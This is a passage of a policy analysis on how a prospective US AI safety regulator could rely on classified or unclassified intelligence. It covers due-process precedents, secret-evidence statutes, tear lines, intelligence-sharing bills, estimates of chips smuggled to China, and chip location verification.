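The closest precedent for a safety regulator is probably the case of two Saudi pilots whose certificates the Federal Aviation Administration revoked in 2003. The evidence against them came largely from classified reports, but they saw only the unclassified material. The appeals court read the secret reports itself and ruled in 2004 that they were enough to justify the revocations. The same decision excused the agency from taking public comments.

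A civilian safety agency can therefore win a case even when its key evidence is secret. But the pilots lived abroad, and the court assumed without deciding that the Constitution protected them. An American AI company would have a much stronger claim to that protection.

### What due process entitles a company to know

The Constitution forbids the government from taking property or liberty without due process of law, which normally includes notice of the reasons and a chance to answer them. The leading case on corporate deals and national security involves Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, which bought wind farms in Oregon. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them because they were near a Navy site.

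The courts could review the President's procedure but not his judgment of the risk. In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), Judge Henderson held that the President's order had taken Ralls's property without due process. The court told the government to give Ralls the unclassified evidence the President had relied on and a chance to respond (Justia, *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments*, 2014). The law firm Morgan Lewis pointed out that the ruling did not require the government to disclose anything classified.

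A company gets these rights only if it has lost something that the Constitution protects. DJI argued that being listed had shut it out of its trade, but it still led the world drone market, so the court found no such loss and did not consider whether the department should have warned it first. An AI developer would have a better argument if the government made it withdraw a model it was already selling, since it would lose the use of its own property. The argument is weaker under an approval law like the MONITOR Act, because a company may have no protected interest in an approval it has never received, especially if the statute gives the agency wide discretion.

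Even when due process applies, judges weigh the company's loss and the risk of error against the government's interest in secrecy. Judges in Washington are usually satisfied if the government discloses the unclassified part of the record. Nabizada asked for more detailed summaries or access for a lawyer with a security clearance. The judge refused both, though Nabizada had also left a due process claim out of his complaint.

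The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has asked the government to disclose more. In 2012 it held that Treasury should have tried to give an Oregon charity an unclassified summary of the evidence or let a lawyer with a security clearance see it. The charity still lost most of its case, because the court thought the extra information would not have changed the outcome. Several leading AI developers are based in San Francisco, which is in the Ninth Circuit, and a company can usually sue the federal government in its home district. How much a company learned could therefore depend on where its case was heard, unless Congress named a single court for all such cases.

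### Statutes that allow secret evidence

Congress has passed several security laws that let courts review classified evidence in private. Donohue quotes the provision for listing terrorist organizations, which lets a court uphold a listing if the public record or classified information submitted by the government substantially supports it. The table compares this provision with four others.

| Law | Decisions covered | Provision on secret evidence |
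|---|---|---|
| 8 U.S.C. 1189 | Listing of foreign terrorist organizations | A court may find support for the listing in classified information |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act, 50 U.S.C. 1702(c) | Sanctions and asset freezes | The government may submit classified evidence privately |
| Section 1260H(f), added in 2024 | List of Chinese military companies | The government may submit classified evidence privately |
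| Defense Production Act, 50 U.S.C. 4565(e) | Review of foreign investments | Private submission if the court finds that it needs the information to resolve the case |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), 50 U.S.C. 1806 | Any proceeding in which the government uses surveillance against the person it surveilled | Notice to that person, then private review by a district court |

All but FISA concern foreign threats or foreign owners. None was written for the routine regulation of an American company.

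FISA would affect an AI regulator only in some cases. *United States of America v. China Telecom (Americas) Corporation* (Henderson, 2022) explains how it worked in the FCC's proceeding. The government had to tell China Telecom that it meant to use evidence from surveillance of the company. A district court then had to decide whether the surveillance was lawful and whether the company could see any of the material. The process took more than nine months, from November 2020 to September 2021. The appeals court later vacated the district court's decision as moot because the FCC had won without the evidence.

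An American developer would have these rights only if the government had intercepted the developer's own communications, such as messages between its engineers and the foreign laboratory, rather than just the laboratory's. Even if FISA did apply, nine months would be far too long for a 45-day provisional order under H.R. 9925.

### Whether an AI safety law needs its own clause

A new law might not strictly need a clause on classified evidence. In the pilots' case, the appeals court said judges have inherent authority to read classified material privately when they review an agency's decision. Government lawyers relied on the same authority in *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiffs’ Opposition to Defendants’ Lodging of Material Ex Parte*, citing courts' long practice of reading such material privately in many kinds of cases.

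This argument is harder to make under H.R. 9925, which requires a hearing with full disclosure for developers. A judge could reasonably conclude that Congress had chosen openness for emergency orders. Even if the judge could read a secret report, the Secretary would not thereby be allowed to withhold it at the hearing. Congress would have to change the hearing clause and add one on court review.

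One argument against including such a clause is that officials who know they can use secret evidence may put less effort into finding public evidence. Without a clause, the regulator would have to persuade intelligence agencies to declassify some evidence, or look for another source. However, some well-founded orders would then fail in court, possibly in the most dangerous cases.

If Congress wants a secrecy clause, existing law suggests two limits. The foreign investment law allows information to be submitted privately only when the court needs it to resolve the case. When Congress added the secrecy clause to the military company list in 2024, it also required the Defense Department to give a justification for every company on the public list. An AI law could combine these limits by requiring the regulator to state its reason publicly and having the judge turn to the secret record only if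 the public one could not settle the dispute.

### Fairness and the protection of sources

The strongest reason to show a company the evidence is that secret evidence can be wrong in ways only the other side would notice. In 2004 an FBI agent put Rahinah Ibrahim, a doctoral student at Stanford, on the no-fly list by filling in a form incorrectly. The agent learned of the error nine years later, when her lawyers questioned him under oath. The government had fought her lawsuit for most of that time, citing state secrets.

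Similar mistakes are easy to make with foreign compute. An analyst might see evidence of a purchase of 100,000 Nvidia B200s and record them as 100,000 H100-equivalents. Because a B200 is more than twice as powerful as an H100, the estimate for the 90-day run would be 3.1 × 10^26 operations when it should be about 7.0 × 10^26. A developer's engineer might catch this within minutes, but a judge reviewing the evidence alone probably would not.

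Officials have also exaggerated the danger of disclosure. Trenga (2018), a federal judge, writes that some of the government's security claims may have been overstated or even baseless. His example is the Supreme Court's 1953 decision that let the Air Force withhold a report on a fatal plane crash. After the government declassified the report in the 1990s, people questioned whether it had ever contained the secrets that justified withholding it. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government's lawyer gave the Supreme Court a sealed list of the 11 items most likely to cause serious harm. After losing the case, he said he had "never seen any trace of a threat" from their publication, as *National Security Secrecy* (2017) recounts.

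These examples don't show that secrecy is usually unnecessary. If only six people at the foreign laboratory know its release plans, disclosing a report of what they decided could get the source among them arrested. The United States would also lose that source's reports on later decisions, including warnings about accidents. Courts have long recognized the need for secrecy. In a 1948 passage that Donohue quotes, the Supreme Court called it "intolerable" for judges to overturn executive decisions without seeing the secret information behind them.

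The fairness objection also depends on whom the secret evidence is about, and the case for disclosure is strongest when it is about the developer itself. Nabizada, DJI and China Telecom faced evidence about their own conduct, which they were well placed to answer. In the cluster case, the evidence concerns a foreign laboratory that the American developer may know little about. The developer could still help with technical questions such as chip counts, but it could rarely prove that a source in Shanghai was lying.

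### Unclassified summaries

A summary can tell a company what allegations it has to answer without revealing how the government learned of them. The appeals court in Washington has said that, in limited circumstances, the government may replace the classified evidence with a summary of the "who", "what", "when" and "where" of its allegations.

The no-fly list shows how an agency can do this before anyone goes to court. In 2014 a judge in Oregon ruled that the list gave American travelers no meaningful way to challenge their inclusion. Under the procedure that followed, which Donohue describes, an American who is denied boarding and asks for a review can learn whether he or she is on the list. On request, the government then identifies the criterion it applied and summarizes its information as far as security allows. The traveler can reply before a final decision. A federal appeals court found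 this procedure adequate in 2021.

For the cluster case, a summary might read: "Intelligence indicates that the laboratory has no plan to publish the model or sell access to it in the next 90 days. Analysts have moderate confidence in this." The company could answer with evidence that the laboratory had started hiring sales staff, but the company could not ask whether the source had attended the relevant meeting or only heard about it. If the summary left out that the information was secondhand, it could mislead the judge as well as the company, so the judge should compare the summary with the full report.

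A summary that fully protects the source may be too vague for the company to answer. For example, "Classified information supports the restriction" is safe to publish but doesn't tell the company what it needs to rebut. The regulator could ask the originating agency to approve a summary when the intelligence report arrives, so that they don't have to start negotiating the wording during a lawsuit.

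### Cleared lawyers and experts

Criminal courts already let lawyers with security clearances work on cases involving classified evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants* explains that a judge can limit disclosure to cleared members of the defense team and let the government use unclassified summaries. If the judge finds that the defendant still cannot get a fair trial, the government may have to drop a charge. Congress could give an AI regulator a similar choice between sharing evidence with a company's cleared lawyer and defending its order without that evidence.

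A security-cleared lawyer for the company would read the report in a secure room and challenge it at a closed hearing. The lawyer could not discuss the report with the company, and so might miss an obvious answer to it. British courts use a similar system, in which "special advocates" represent people who may not see the evidence. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that the government must tell a man under a strict counterterrorism order enough about the allegations for him to instruct his advocate.

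In an AI case, the lawyer would also need a cleared engineer, because a lawyer might not know that a B200 is more powerful than an H100 or that 50 percent utilization would be unusually high. Big developers could probably find both among their staff and outside advisers, but a small company might have neither. The judge could appoint a cleared technical expert as special master to question the analysts, which would help companies of any size.

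The government can also revoke a lawyer's clearance. After President Trump revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who often represents whistleblowers, Judge Ali ordered the government to restore it. The Justice Department argued on appeal that only the executive branch can decide who has access to secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored* (2026). The appeals court scheduled argument for May 14, 2026, according to the *Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee Mark S. Zaid* (2026). If the department's view prevails, officials could weaken a developer's case by revoking its lawyer's clearance.

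Judges have occasionally claimed a larger role in deciding who may see classified information. In 2009, Judge Royce Lamberth decided, over the government's objection, that cleared lawyers in a civil suit had a need to know classified information that their clients already possessed, the Federation of American Scientists reported. He vacated the ruling after the parties settled, so it is not a precedent. The AI statute could settle the question by expressly allowing judges to admit cleared lawyers. It could also protect those lawyers from removal without cause while a case is pending.

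### A domestic order whose decisive fact is secret

No court appears to have ruled on a safety order against an American company with no alleged foreign ties where the order depends on a secret fact because the public evidence is too weak to support it. The pilots were foreigners. In 2003 the appeals court in Washington upheld an asset freeze on a Texas charity and rejected its claim to see the classified evidence, but the charity was accused of funding Hamas and the public evidence against it was substantial.

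A judge might extend those decisions to an AI company, especially if the order was short and the company had received a useful summary. Or the judge might share Gorsuch's doubts and strike the order down for lack of public evidence. The company could also argue that publishing a model is speech. If the court agreed, the government might have to meet a stricter test than substantial evidence.

The government could instead invoke the state-secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosing it would harm national security. But that would usually hurt a regulator that needed the evidence to defend its order. Courts have also not settled whether judges may use privileged evidence to decide who wins. In April 2026 the Supreme Court vacated a ruling in a dispute over this issue and sent the case back without the full answer the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's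 *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026).

A court ruling would often come too late to help the company. DJI waited 19 months for its ruling on the January 2025 list, and by then the Defense Department had issued a new list with new reasons. A 90-day restriction would end long before a normal lawsuit did. Courts can hear a dispute that is already over if it was too short to litigate and is likely to recur, and the appeals court did so for part of the *Ralls* case. Such a ruling might help the company with its next model. To protect the current one, the company would have to ask for an emergency injunction, and the judge might have only a few days to study a report that had taken analysts months to write.

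A regulator can reduce the risk by never basing the restriction itself on secret evidence. Under the rule outlined for the cluster case, a public finding about the model justifies the 90-day restriction, and intelligence can only shorten it. A judge who refused to consider the secret report could still uphold the original restriction. The company could challenge a refusal to lift it early, but it would be asking for an exception based on a few press reports.

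This design would not work for an emergency order against a developer whose weights a foreign service is stealing, because the theft is the reason for the order. If the only evidence is an intercepted message, the Secretary could, with the originating agency's permission, tell the developer which servers' logs to check. If the logs showed that someone was copying the weights, the Secretary could base the order on them instead of the message.

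## Declassified summaries and open sources

A regulator that could work from unclassified evidence would need no cleared engineers, secure rooms or secret annexes, and a judge would be more likely to uphold its orders. It could ask the intelligence agencies to remove sensitive details from their reports. It could also use sources that were never secret, such as company accounts, criminal charges and commercial satellite photographs.

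### Tear lines

Intelligence agencies often put two versions of a report on the same page. The top part contains the full account. Beneath a printed line, the authors repeat the main finding without anything that would identify the source, and give that text a lower classification or none. Officials used to tear the page along the line and pass on the bottom half, which gave the "tear line" its name. For the regulator, the process might run like this:

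1. The regulator tells the originating agency what it needs to know, who will read the answer and whether it hopes to publish it.
2. The analysts draft the shorter text. They leave out names, dates and collection methods, and often round the numbers.
3. Every agency whose intelligence went into the report checks the draft and may object.
4. The regulator uses the text as its new marking allows. An unclassified text is not always public, because the agency may release it only to officials and certain companies.

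Lowering a report's classification can help even if the report stays classified. If the analysts get a Top Secret report down to Secret, engineers who hold only a Secret clearance can read it.

If the originating agency refuses, the regulator can appeal to the DNI. Executive Order 13526 lets the DNI declassify or downgrade information about intelligence sources, methods or activities after consulting the head of the originating agency. The order doesn't require the agency's consent, so the DNI could overrule the CIA, but seems unlikely to do so over a 90-day delay to a commercial product.

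The tear line may omit details an engineer needs. Suppose a source at a supplier copies a delivery record for 5,500 servers with eight B200s each, or about 99,000 H100-equivalents. The tear line might state only that the foreign laboratory "probably has about 100,000". The engineer could not tell whether that figure came from a delivery record or from an estimate based on a photograph of the cooling equipment, which could be off by a factor of two.

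Tear lines work better when the reader can check the claim. If a tear line lists three internet addresses that a foreign intelligence service uses, a developer can search its own logs for them. Nobody outside a foreign laboratory can easily check a statement about its release plans.

Officials can also release only what suits their policy. In October 2002, the CIA published a short paper on Iraq's weapons a few days after finishing a secret estimate on the same subject. A Senate inquiry later found that the public version had dropped phrases such as "we judge", which marked conclusions as opinions, and had not named the agencies that disagreed. Readers therefore saw more certainty than the analysts had expressed.

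Section 307 of S. 4615, the Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027, would provide a modest check by requiring notice to the two intelligence committees and the Archivist when the DNI uses the power described above, or when an agency declassifies something because the public interest outweighs the need for secrecy. The Senate Intelligence Committee complains that it has historically not received timely notice when agency heads declassify intelligence. In its report, the committee also asks for a copy of the released material.

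Committee members could then compare the release with the full report, though they could not tell the public what was missing. Section 307 also seems to leave out the most ordinary case, in which an agency declassifies its own report because the contents no longer need protection.

### Strategic declassification

Chung argues that the government should deliberately downgrade some intelligence and give it to exporters and allies, a practice he calls strategic declassification. His precedent is the period before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, when the United States released assessments of Russia's military buildup and its plans to stage a pretext for war. Chung says this undercut Russian disinformation, rallied allies and helped Ukraine prepare.

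The precedent is encouraging, but Russia's buildup around Ukraine was unusually easy to confirm. Commercial satellite photographs showed the troops, and the invasion confirmed the warnings within weeks. The claim that Russia planned to stage a pretext was harder to check. When a reporter asked for the evidence, a State Department spokesman replied that his own statement was the declassified information. A newspaper can print such a claim with a caveat, but a regulator that relied on it in an order would have to persuade a judge that it was evidence.

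Chung proposes giving exporters lists of warning signs drawn from intelligence, such as how smugglers name their shell companies, where they route chips and what patterns their orders follow. A hypothetical entry might describe companies less than a year old that share an address in Kuala Lumpur and order servers in batches just too small to trigger an inspection. An exporter could check its customers against this description without learning how anyone found the pattern.

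Smugglers would read the list too, or hear about it, and change their habits. The list would still slow them down, but the agencies would have to keep updating it. Some honest new companies in Malaysia would probably lose orders.

A warning also makes it harder for a company to claim later that it did not know. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that Jensen Huang admitted in early December that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Nvidia says it did not know, but a Republican senator is demanding the Commerce Department's letters to the company, which would show what officials had told it.

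Chung would also use intelligence to expand the Unverified List, a public list of foreign companies whose legitimacy BIS cannot confirm. He writes that the list now relies on exporters to collect statements from customers, and that adversaries can easily game these statements. Adding a company to the list discloses that the government suspects it without revealing the source of the suspicion.

He would also share more intelligence with the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. This could help an AI regulator indirectly, because a version of the intelligence written for South Korea might still be classified but would already omit the most sensitive details.

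Most of these products would serve BIS better than a safety regulator, because they concern chips and customers. The regulator would benefit mainly from exporters' reports of suspicious buyers, which would not normally be classified.

### Section 701 and who hears first

Section 701 of S. 4615 would set up a tear-line program for AI developers. The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center would have 180 days to start a three-year pilot that shares intelligence about foreign attempts to exploit American AI systems. ExecutiveGov reports that the House committee's bill would write the center into law and expand it.

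The U.S. Senate text would require the center to adopt procedures for downgrading intelligence. It suggests tear lines, classified annexes and briefings for company employees with clearances. The center could brief companies one at a time or in groups, but could not choose participants in a way that gave one company a competitive advantage.

The pilot would limit both who could join and which subjects it covered. A participant must supply AI services or critical infrastructure to an intelligence agency or the Defense Department, so a developer that sold only to hospitals could not join. The text also says a participant must be "a United States citizen", which is an odd requirement for a company. The subjects include theft, sabotage, foreign misuse of American models and the copying of a model's abilities through its outputs, but not foreign clusters or laboratories' release plans.

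The committee also wants a second channel to reach a wider audience. In its report, it directs the FBI's counterintelligence division and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to brief AI companies and researchers, including academics and nonprofits. The committee also favors faster clearances or one-time access to classified information for leading vendors and researchers.

According to Axios, the President's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, called for a similar program by October. AI companies and national security agencies would share threat intelligence and jointly attack AI models to find weaknesses. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes these partnerships as for willing companies. None of the three plans includes a role for a civilian regulator.

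Agencies have practical reasons to brief companies first. The regulator does not exist yet, while the companies own the systems under attack and can block a hostile account within an hour. The agencies also want to see the companies' logs and use their models. According to Government Executive (2026), NSPM-11 directs the FBI and the DNI's office, among others, to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies, partly so that security staff get the newest models faster.

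Companies may also speak more freely when no one present can penalize them. Section 701 would bar the pilot from setting standards or requirements for AI development, which would probably make it easier for a developer to admit a problem.

But the order could leave the regulator knowing less than the companies it oversees. Under section 701, participants could share the intelligence only with one another and with intelligence agencies unless the NSA allowed more. A regulator in Commerce would be neither a participant nor an intelligence agency. If the NSA told a developer that a foreign service had copied its weights, H.R. 9925 would require the developer to report the incident within 72 hours, but section 701 would forbid it to pass on the NSA's tip. The developer could presumably report what it found in its own logs. If it found nothing there, it would have to leave the tip out or ask the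 NSA for permission to share it.

The secrecy clause has one advantage for a regulator. Participants could use the intelligence only to detect, prevent or reduce malicious foreign activity, so a company could not cite an NSA briefing about a Chinese rival to argue for a quick release of its own model.

Congress could close most of the gap by requiring the NSA to send the regulator every tear line it sends to a developer. Once the agency has decided that a company's employees may read a text, letting a few officials read it too adds little risk. The regulator would have to answer FOIA requests, which the agencies might object to, but the exemptions for classified information and for intelligence sources and methods would cover most of what they wanted to protect.

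### Estimates of smuggled chips

Researchers have learned a lot about foreign computing power without using classified information. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent outside China.

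Epoch AI assumed that every smuggled chip has to be diverted from its lawful route and sold in China, so it estimated the figure separately from diversions and from sales.

Indictments, a plea deal and news reports describe a dozen alleged cases of diversion, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nine-tenths of that total. In the larger one, prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro in connection with $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other involves Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, although Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 went, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none of them reached China.

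It then adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations and for smuggling that nobody has detected. A simplified version of the sum shows how much depends on the second adjustment. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really arrived, the total would be

- 150,000 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 190,000 if investigators and reporters find 80 percent of smuggling,
- 150,000 ÷ 0.25 = 600,000 if they find 25 percent, and
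- 150,000 ÷ 0.10 = 1.5 million if they find 10 percent.

Epoch AI uses a median detection rate of about 25 percent, drawing partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud because there is almost no direct evidence about chips. The range is 10 to 80 percent in the main text, but a note gives the upper end as 60 percent.

Epoch AI estimated resale by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. It assumed that 38 to 150 dealers each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips in 2024, then added an amount for buyers who deal with smugglers directly. The median was 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 for diversion. Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging thousands of random draws, with more weight on diversion. Averaging narrows the range, perhaps too much, because several cases appear in both estimates.

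*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had already estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024. Part of the evidence came from 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS (2025) calls this data patchy and probably unreliable. A dealer can easily exaggerate, and two dealers can advertise the same chips.

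The table uses Epoch AI's own comparison, which also includes an estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk. The ranges are 90 percent intervals.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
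| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its resale method from CNAS. A mistake about the number of dealers could therefore affect all three estimates. ChinaTalk writes in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that it hopes the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate of its own.

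### Photographs, power, filings and indictments

Commercial satellite companies sell images detailed enough to show a data center's cooling units. An analyst can count the units, estimate how much heat they remove and work out roughly how much electricity the site uses. Anyone can buy the same images, so a developer could dispute the count in court. Outsiders and government analysts face the same limits when using these images.

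Power data is more useful for large sites than for small ones. At 1,400 watts per chip, including its share of servers and cooling, a hidden cluster of 15,000 H100s would draw about 21 megawatts, but a factory or an ordinary cloud data center might draw as much. Chinese local governments also publish investment approvals and tenders that mention power and equipment. In July 2025, Bloomberg reporters used such documents to find plans for more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in western China. But a company may never obtain the chips it plans to install.

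Company filings are best for estimating global totals. Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips Nvidia has sold by splitting the company's reported quarterly AI chip revenue by model and dividing by estimated prices. Epoch can check the result against Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips and 3 million Blackwell-generation chips through October 2025.

But subtraction cannot find the smuggled chips. By Epoch AI's median estimate, they make up about 3 percent of the world's stock, so a small error in the global total would hide all of them. Sales figures by country can also mislead. In its 2025 fiscal year, Nvidia billed about 18 percent of its revenue to Singapore but shipped less than 2 percent there.

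Indictments give details that filings lack, including dates, routes and chip models. In the Supermicro case, which involves $2.5 billion worth of servers, prosecutors allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. They say only that most of the rest went there too. An indictment rarely shows what the final buyer did with the chips.

Some cases never reach an indictment. The Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed in 2024. By December 1, 2026, Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) had collected 78 sources on the case, but most of the account still came from unnamed officials. There were no public charges or court filings, so a regulator waiting for an indictment would have learned nothing from the courts in those two years.

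### Chip location verification

The Chip Security Act would create a new source of unclassified evidence. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The bill was due to go into the Senate's annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Negotiators were expected to release the final text of the defense bill in December.

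The bill would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. Chipmakers would also have to report possible diversion, as the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* explains. Inspections, company statements and electronic "pings" could all count as verification. A ping would work roughly as follows:

1. A server at a known location sends a random number to the chip.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back. The signature proves which chip replied.
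3. The server measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away.

A chip moved from Kuala Lumpur to Inner Mongolia, over 4,000 kilometers away, would take at least 40 milliseconds to answer a Malaysian server, so a faster reply would rule out that move. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network also causes delays. A smuggler could also keep the chip offline, but if 2,000 chips in one building stopped replying in the same week, BIS could send an inspector there.

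The industry disagrees about whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Rep. Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. Developers of the delay method have already demonstrated it on H100s (Dorsey, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, 2026).

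Nvidia has also campaigned against "kill switches" in its chips. *The Chip Security Act*, the CAIS Action Fund's advocacy page for the bill of that name, quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring kill switches or geofencing (stopping a chip from working outside an approved area).

How good the evidence is will depend on the details. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March text lets Commerce choose among the methods and that "periodic" inspections would satisfy it. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, sensibly objects that a company that knows the inspection date can move chips in or out beforehand. The text also gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement.

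BIS would probably hold the results. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency as having far too few resources to follow smugglers through many countries. If Congress told BIS to share the data, a safety regulator in the same department could receive it over an ordinary computer network. Its engineers could see, for example, that the number of chips responding from Malaysia had fallen from 36,000 in March to 20,000 in June. The data would not show who was renting the chips or for what purpose, and the system would miss Chinese-made chips and most chips already smuggled into China.

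### The cluster case without secrets

The table separates what the regulator could learn in the cluster case without secrets from what a classified report might add.

| Question | Unclassified evidence | What a classified report could add |
|---|---|---|
| Is the American model dangerous? | The regulator's own tests | Very little |
| Could the laboratory have 100,000 H100-equivalents? | Estimates of China's stock, tenders, photographs | Whether it really has them |
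| How large was the training run? | Technical papers, usually after release | Dates and chip use before release |
| Will it publish the model within 90 days? | Past releases, job advertisements, Chinese registration lists | What the laboratory has decided |

A regulator can answer the second question fairly well from public evidence. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from lawful imports and its own factories alone. A cluster of 100,000 would use about 8 percent of that, so it is possible even without smuggled chips. A better estimate of smuggling would therefore not change the regulator's decision.

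The release plans matter more. Suppose the laboratory published nine of its last ten models, usually about a month after training, and has just finished this one. The regulator might put the chance of publication on day 30 at 90 percent. If criminals could then do all the remaining harm with the foreign model, and harm is spread evenly over the 90 days, the share that would happen anyway is

0.9 × 60 ÷ 90 = 0.6.

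That is exactly the cutoff in the earlier example. A report that the laboratory was reserving the model for its government would lower the share to nearly zero and justify the full delay. A report that the laboratory would publish the model on day 7 would raise the share to 83 ÷ 90, or 92 percent, and the regulator should then release the American model early.

The secret report would matter less if the laboratory had published only one of its last ten models. The same calculation would then give 7 percent, and only strong evidence of a change of plan would sway the regulator.

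In the close case, a one-sentence tear line on whether the laboratory plans to publish would decide the matter. If the originating agency refused to provide even that, the regulator would have only the public record. The sample rule lifts a restriction early only when the share is above 60 percent, so the American model would stay off the open market for the full 90 days unless the foreign laboratory published first.
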